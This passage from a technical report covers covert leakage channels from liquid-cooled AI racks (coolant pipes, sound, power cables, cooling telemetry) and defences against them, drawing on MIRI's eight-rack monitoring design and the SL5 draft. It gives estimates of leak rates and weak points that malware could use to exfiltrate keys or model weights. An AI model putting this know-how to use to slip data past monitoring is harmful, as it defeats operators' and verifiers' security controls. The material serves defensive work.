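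Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals out. For electrical conduits that leave a TEMPEST enclosure, NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) requires a non-metallic section at least 150 mm long just outside the shield. Designers can interrupt a coolant pipe with a non-metallic hose in the same way, but the coolant still conducts across the gap. With the illustrative conductivity used earlier for a water-glycol mixture, 150 mm of coolant in a 17 cm pipe has a resistance of only about 33 ohms. A longer hose would isolate the pipe better. Welding the metal pipe to the shield where it passes through also helps, because the weld grounds both the pipe and the coolant.

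Liquid cooling does not fix the weakest parts of a shield. The NAVFAC handbook ranks doors as the main weakness, followed by bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and finally ducts, vents and drains. It describes a US Army study in which routine use reduced the shielding of some door types by as much as 15 dB in four months.

### Monitoring a quieter hall

Lower fan noise helps both the attacker and the defender. If the noise in a band falls by 20 dB, the signal-to-noise ratio at each side's microphone rises by 20 dB. The defender can then take away the attacker's gain by playing random noise from loudspeakers. Unlike fan noise, this noise can cover exactly the band where the electronics are loudest, and the defender can subtract it from the recordings because its waveform is known. MIRI cites a test on ordinary radios in which such subtraction removed 39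 dB of the defender's own noise.

The defender can also switch the noise off briefly and listen. A hidden transmitter 3 m away would detect the silence about 9 milliseconds later, and the last sound it sent would take up to another 9 milliseconds to reach the sensor. MIRI considers this method particularly effective for sound because sound travels so slowly. But echoes would make it ineffective in many halls. If echoes take one second to fade by 60 dB, the defender's own noise drops by only about 1 dB in 18 milliseconds. The method would need sound-absorbing material around the racks, or longer pauses. Longer pauses are safe against software-only transmitters because servers do not normally have microphones, so the malware could not detect the silence.

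Malware that reached the monitoring system could also use its microphones or vibration sensors to receive covert signals, so the sensors need their own wired network. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans microphones and cameras used for collaboration from its Red Zones. The ban is meant to prevent eavesdropping on conversations, but an operator who wanted acoustic monitoring would probably need an explicit exception.

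Training jobs make covert acoustic signals harder to detect because their power swings change the sound of the electronics from moment to moment. A monitor would need recordings of normal jobs for comparison, and it might still miss a faint signal that malware hid among the normal changes.

### Isolating the cooling controls

Security teams often overlook cooling controls. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, said "people aren't thinking about" such systems, although an attacker could use them to shut down a data centre. Cooling controls could also be one end of a covert channel.

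The safest arrangement is a cooling network with no route to the servers or to the outside. But some connections are hard to avoid, because servers need to shut down if coolant leaks and operators want to see temperatures remotely. A pair of wires carrying an on/off signal can replace a network link for the leak alarm. Malware could try to signal through false alarms, but staff would soon notice them.

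Remote temperature readings are harder to make safe. A one-way link, called a data diode, stops outsiders from sending commands in but still lets readings out. Making the readings less detailed reduces the possible leak but doesn't eliminate it. If the operator exports one temperature every 15 minutes, rounded to one of eight values, each reading carries up to 3 bits. A single sensor could then leak up to 288 bits a day, enough for a 256-bit key. Exporting only alarms, or keeping the readings inside the secure area, would be safer.

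Isolation does not help if someone has tampered with the equipment before delivery. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists cooling systems among the equipment that attackers could alter before installation. It also finds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. For a coolant pipe, this means designing the opening in the shield before anyone installs the plumbing.

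### CDU inside or outside the boundary

All the heat has to leave the secure area, so moving the CDU cannot by itself remove a thermal signal. The CDU's position determines which liquid crosses the area's boundary and who can reach the controls and records.

| | CDU inside | CDU outside |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid that crosses | Building water | The racks' own coolant |
| Pump controls | Inside the secure area | Need separate protection |
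| Pressure changes from the CDU's pumps | Mostly stay inside | Reach the racks from outside |
| Detailed cooling records | Inside | Outside |
| Maintenance staff | Have to enter | Can work outside |

An inside CDU is usually better for secrecy. Malware in the building's controls would have to change the temperature or flow of the building water, and the CDU would correct much of that change before it reached the racks. Sound and heat from the racks could still pass through the heat exchanger, but outside sensors would measure only the combined effect of all the racks the CDU serves.

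Putting the CDUs inside the enclosure takes up space and complicates access. Supermicro's blueprint provides four CDUs for 16 racks, so a group of eight might need two. Technicians who service them would have to meet the rules for the secure area. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present there at all times and an escort for visitors without the highest clearance. Sidecars are a poor fit because they would require large vents again.

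An outside CDU is riskier if it also serves other racks. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* bars utilities for other areas from passing through a secure room unless the responsible official approves protective measures. A shared CDU outside the room does not clearly break that rule, but its coolant and records would connect the secure racks to the others. Tenants may have little choice. Lawfare reports that multi-tenant sites make up more than 90% of public data centres. A tenant that cannot control the building's cooling could still ask for its own CDU.

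### A defence design for eight racks

MIRI's May 2026 survey includes the most specific defence plan for dense AI racks. The plan encloses eight GB300 racks, which NVIDIA treats as one building block. These racks are hybrid-cooled, so the design has to handle both air and coolant.

| Path | Barrier | Noise or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, openings with at least two right-angle bends | Jammers aimed at the racks, antennas that listen for other signals |
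| Power cables | Filters | Noise at frequencies the filters let through |
| Sound in air | The same metal | Noise sources and microphones |
| Sound in solids | Air gaps between racks, vibration isolation underneath | Inspection |
| Coolant | Falling water in a clear tank, grounding | Inspection of the tank |
| Optical fibre | Equipment that receives and resends the data at the boundary | Optical sensors |
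| Tunnels | A glass plate under each rack that shatters if drilled | Inspection |

Power cables show why one layer of protection is not enough. Commercial filters usually let through frequencies in the kilohertz range as well as the mains frequency. A cable that passes a 10 kHz band can carry 10 kbit/s if the signal is as strong as the noise. The eight racks have 64 cables, for a total of 640 kbit/s. With a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the total rises to 4.3 Mbit/s. MIRI expects added noise to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bit/s each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kbit/s, a large part of the leakage that the design tolerates.

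MIRI's estimate that a metal panel blocks 88 dB of ultrasound is optimistic because the calculation suits thick metal. A steel sheet 1 mm thick is light enough for sound to shake, and a standard estimate based on its weight is that it blocks about 55 dB at 10 kHz and 75 dB at 100 kHz. Either would be ample in an enclosure without gaps, but gaps would probably leak more sound than the panels.

The coolant tank would be awkward to build. Eight Vera Rubin racks need about 2,700 litres per minute, so a tank holding 30 seconds of flow would contain about 1.4 m³. Water that falls through air also loses pressure and picks up oxygen and dirt, which could clog or corrode the fine channels in cold plates. Placing the CDU inside the enclosure and the tanks on the building-water side would protect the cold plates. The supply and return pipes would each need a gap, and heat signals would still get through.

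Inspectors would search for planted hardware, and in some cases take servers apart. If a fraction p of the racks contains a hidden device and inspectors check n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that every check of an affected rack succeeds. Ten checks have a 65% chance of success if one rack in ten has a device, but less than 10% if one in a hundred does. Inspectors would need to check about 300 racks to reach 95% in the second case. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten would cost $40 million and destroying 300 would cost $1.2 billion. Thorough teardowns therefore work better as a deterrent than as a complete search.

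MIRI estimates that the parts for the eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers build most high-grade power filters to order, so the price of mass-produced ones is uncertain. Guards, inspectors and destroyed hardware would cost extra.

The plan is a desk study based on three weeks of research, and MIRI says that a future agreement's members would probably want to build a prototype and attack it. The plan is also designed only to stop a facility owner who has accepted monitoring, and who would lose by being caught even once, from secretly running or training AI models. A few kilobits per second are nearly useless for that, so the plan tolerates leaks at that rate, but they would be enough to expose an encryption key.

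Most of the plan has little to do with liquid cooling. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines.

### The stricter SL5 draft

In the March 2026 draft of SL5, Thiergart and colleagues start from the opposite position, assuming that the operator is trustworthy as an organisation and that a foreign state is trying to steal its models, possibly with an insider's help. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029.

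The draft requires the systems that process the most sensitive models to be in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures. The Red Zone around the racks needs TEMPEST measures, including radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. It also needs walls that keep speech from being overheard. These walls should also weaken airborne coil whine, but they do little to reduce vibration in a pipe that passes through them.

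The two sets of US rules behind these requirements are easy to confuse. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a room built to the intelligence community's ICD 705 rules is not by itself secure against radio leakage, and ICD 705 projects leave most utility pipes and ducts untreated where they cross the shielding. According to the same article, NSA 94-106 requires shielding on all six sides and sets performance levels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. An operator who applied only ICD 705 could end up with good walls but an untreated coolant pipe.

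Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the racks need shielding that meets the full NSA specification or a reduced one, and the question is still open. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to the full specification reach 100 dB of attenuation in tests. It chose a cheaper enclosure because airflow, power cables and optical links make 100 dB hard to reach around AI racks. Full liquid cooling removes the airflow problem, but the racks still need power cables and optical links.

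SL5 also treats large and small secrets differently. Hardware limits how much data can leave the network that holds the models, so that copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. Keys go into protected storage on the accelerator, which the rest of the server cannot read. This protects a short key better than any realistic amount of shielding, because malware on the server cannot send a key it cannot read. Protected storage would not stop malware that had taken it over.

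### Gaps in official guidance

US government guidance for AI data centres does not yet cover these questions. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, deals only with the computing environment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the building and the systems that manage power and cooling to a separate effort. It mentions attacks on cooling only as a way to shut a data centre down. It briefly lists side-channel attacks and "malicious power/thermal attacks" in a passage on shared facilities, but none of its six groups of recommendations covers emissions.

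NIST has begun work on the missing parts. Its July workshop on AI data centres included a session on facility controls, construction and physical security (NIST, 2026). It is also revising its general guide to industrial control systems (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, NIST, 2026). That guide would apply to pumps and CDUs, though it is not specific to data centres.

The gap extends beyond NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train advanced models, and found that the standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" outside classified settings. It proposes starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding requirements for AI. That baseline leaves out SC-31, the control on covert channel analysis, so an operator who followed this advice would have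 to add it. The March draft of SL5, which covers only measures with long lead times, does not add it either.

### Measurements before and after a conversion

Operators can fill part of this gap themselves. IAPS notes that proprietary designs make AI hardware difficult for independent researchers to study, but an operator converting a hall to liquid cooling has access to the equipment before and after the change. The operator should make the first recordings before removing the fans, and use the same workloads and sensor positions for the later ones.

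| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Background sound in narrow bands, up to at least 20 kHz | Whether noise fell where coil whine is strongest |
| Sound and vibration while one GPU, one tray and then a whole rack follow a known load pattern | How far away each can be detected |
| Vibration on pipes on both sides of the boundary | Whether the pipes carry signals past the walls |
| Radio leakage around doors, seams and pipes | Whether the conversion weakened the shield |
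| Voltage and current on power cables and metal pipes | What leaves as a conducted emission |
| Cooling records during a planned change in load | Who could read a thermal signal |

If the conversion also changes the servers, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cooling. Recording an old server with its fans stopped for a few seconds would show how much noise the fans contributed. In the new hall, the operator could play recorded fan noise to see how much the quieter background helps a microphone.

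Shielding should also be tested under realistic conditions. NAVFAC requires its enclosures to provide 100 dB of shielding against radio waves from 50 MHz to 10 GHz, and 60 dB against magnetic fields at 14 kHz, with ventilation running and filters carrying current. For a liquid-cooled enclosure, the operator should also test with coolant in the pipes, because an empty pipe has a much higher cutoff frequency. On complex projects, NAVFAC recommends first building a trial enclosure 2.4 m on each side, where the operator could test a coolant pipe cheaply.

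The results give an SNR for each path, which Shannon's formula converts to a maximum data rate. If the operator changes a 256-bit key every day, a channel must carry less than about 0.003 bit/s to keep the whole key from leaking before the next change. In a band 1 kHz wide, that limit is an SNR of about −57 dB. A signal this weak would not show up in a single short recording, but the operator could detect it in about 40 minutes by repeating a known load pattern and averaging the recordings, if the background noise stays steady.
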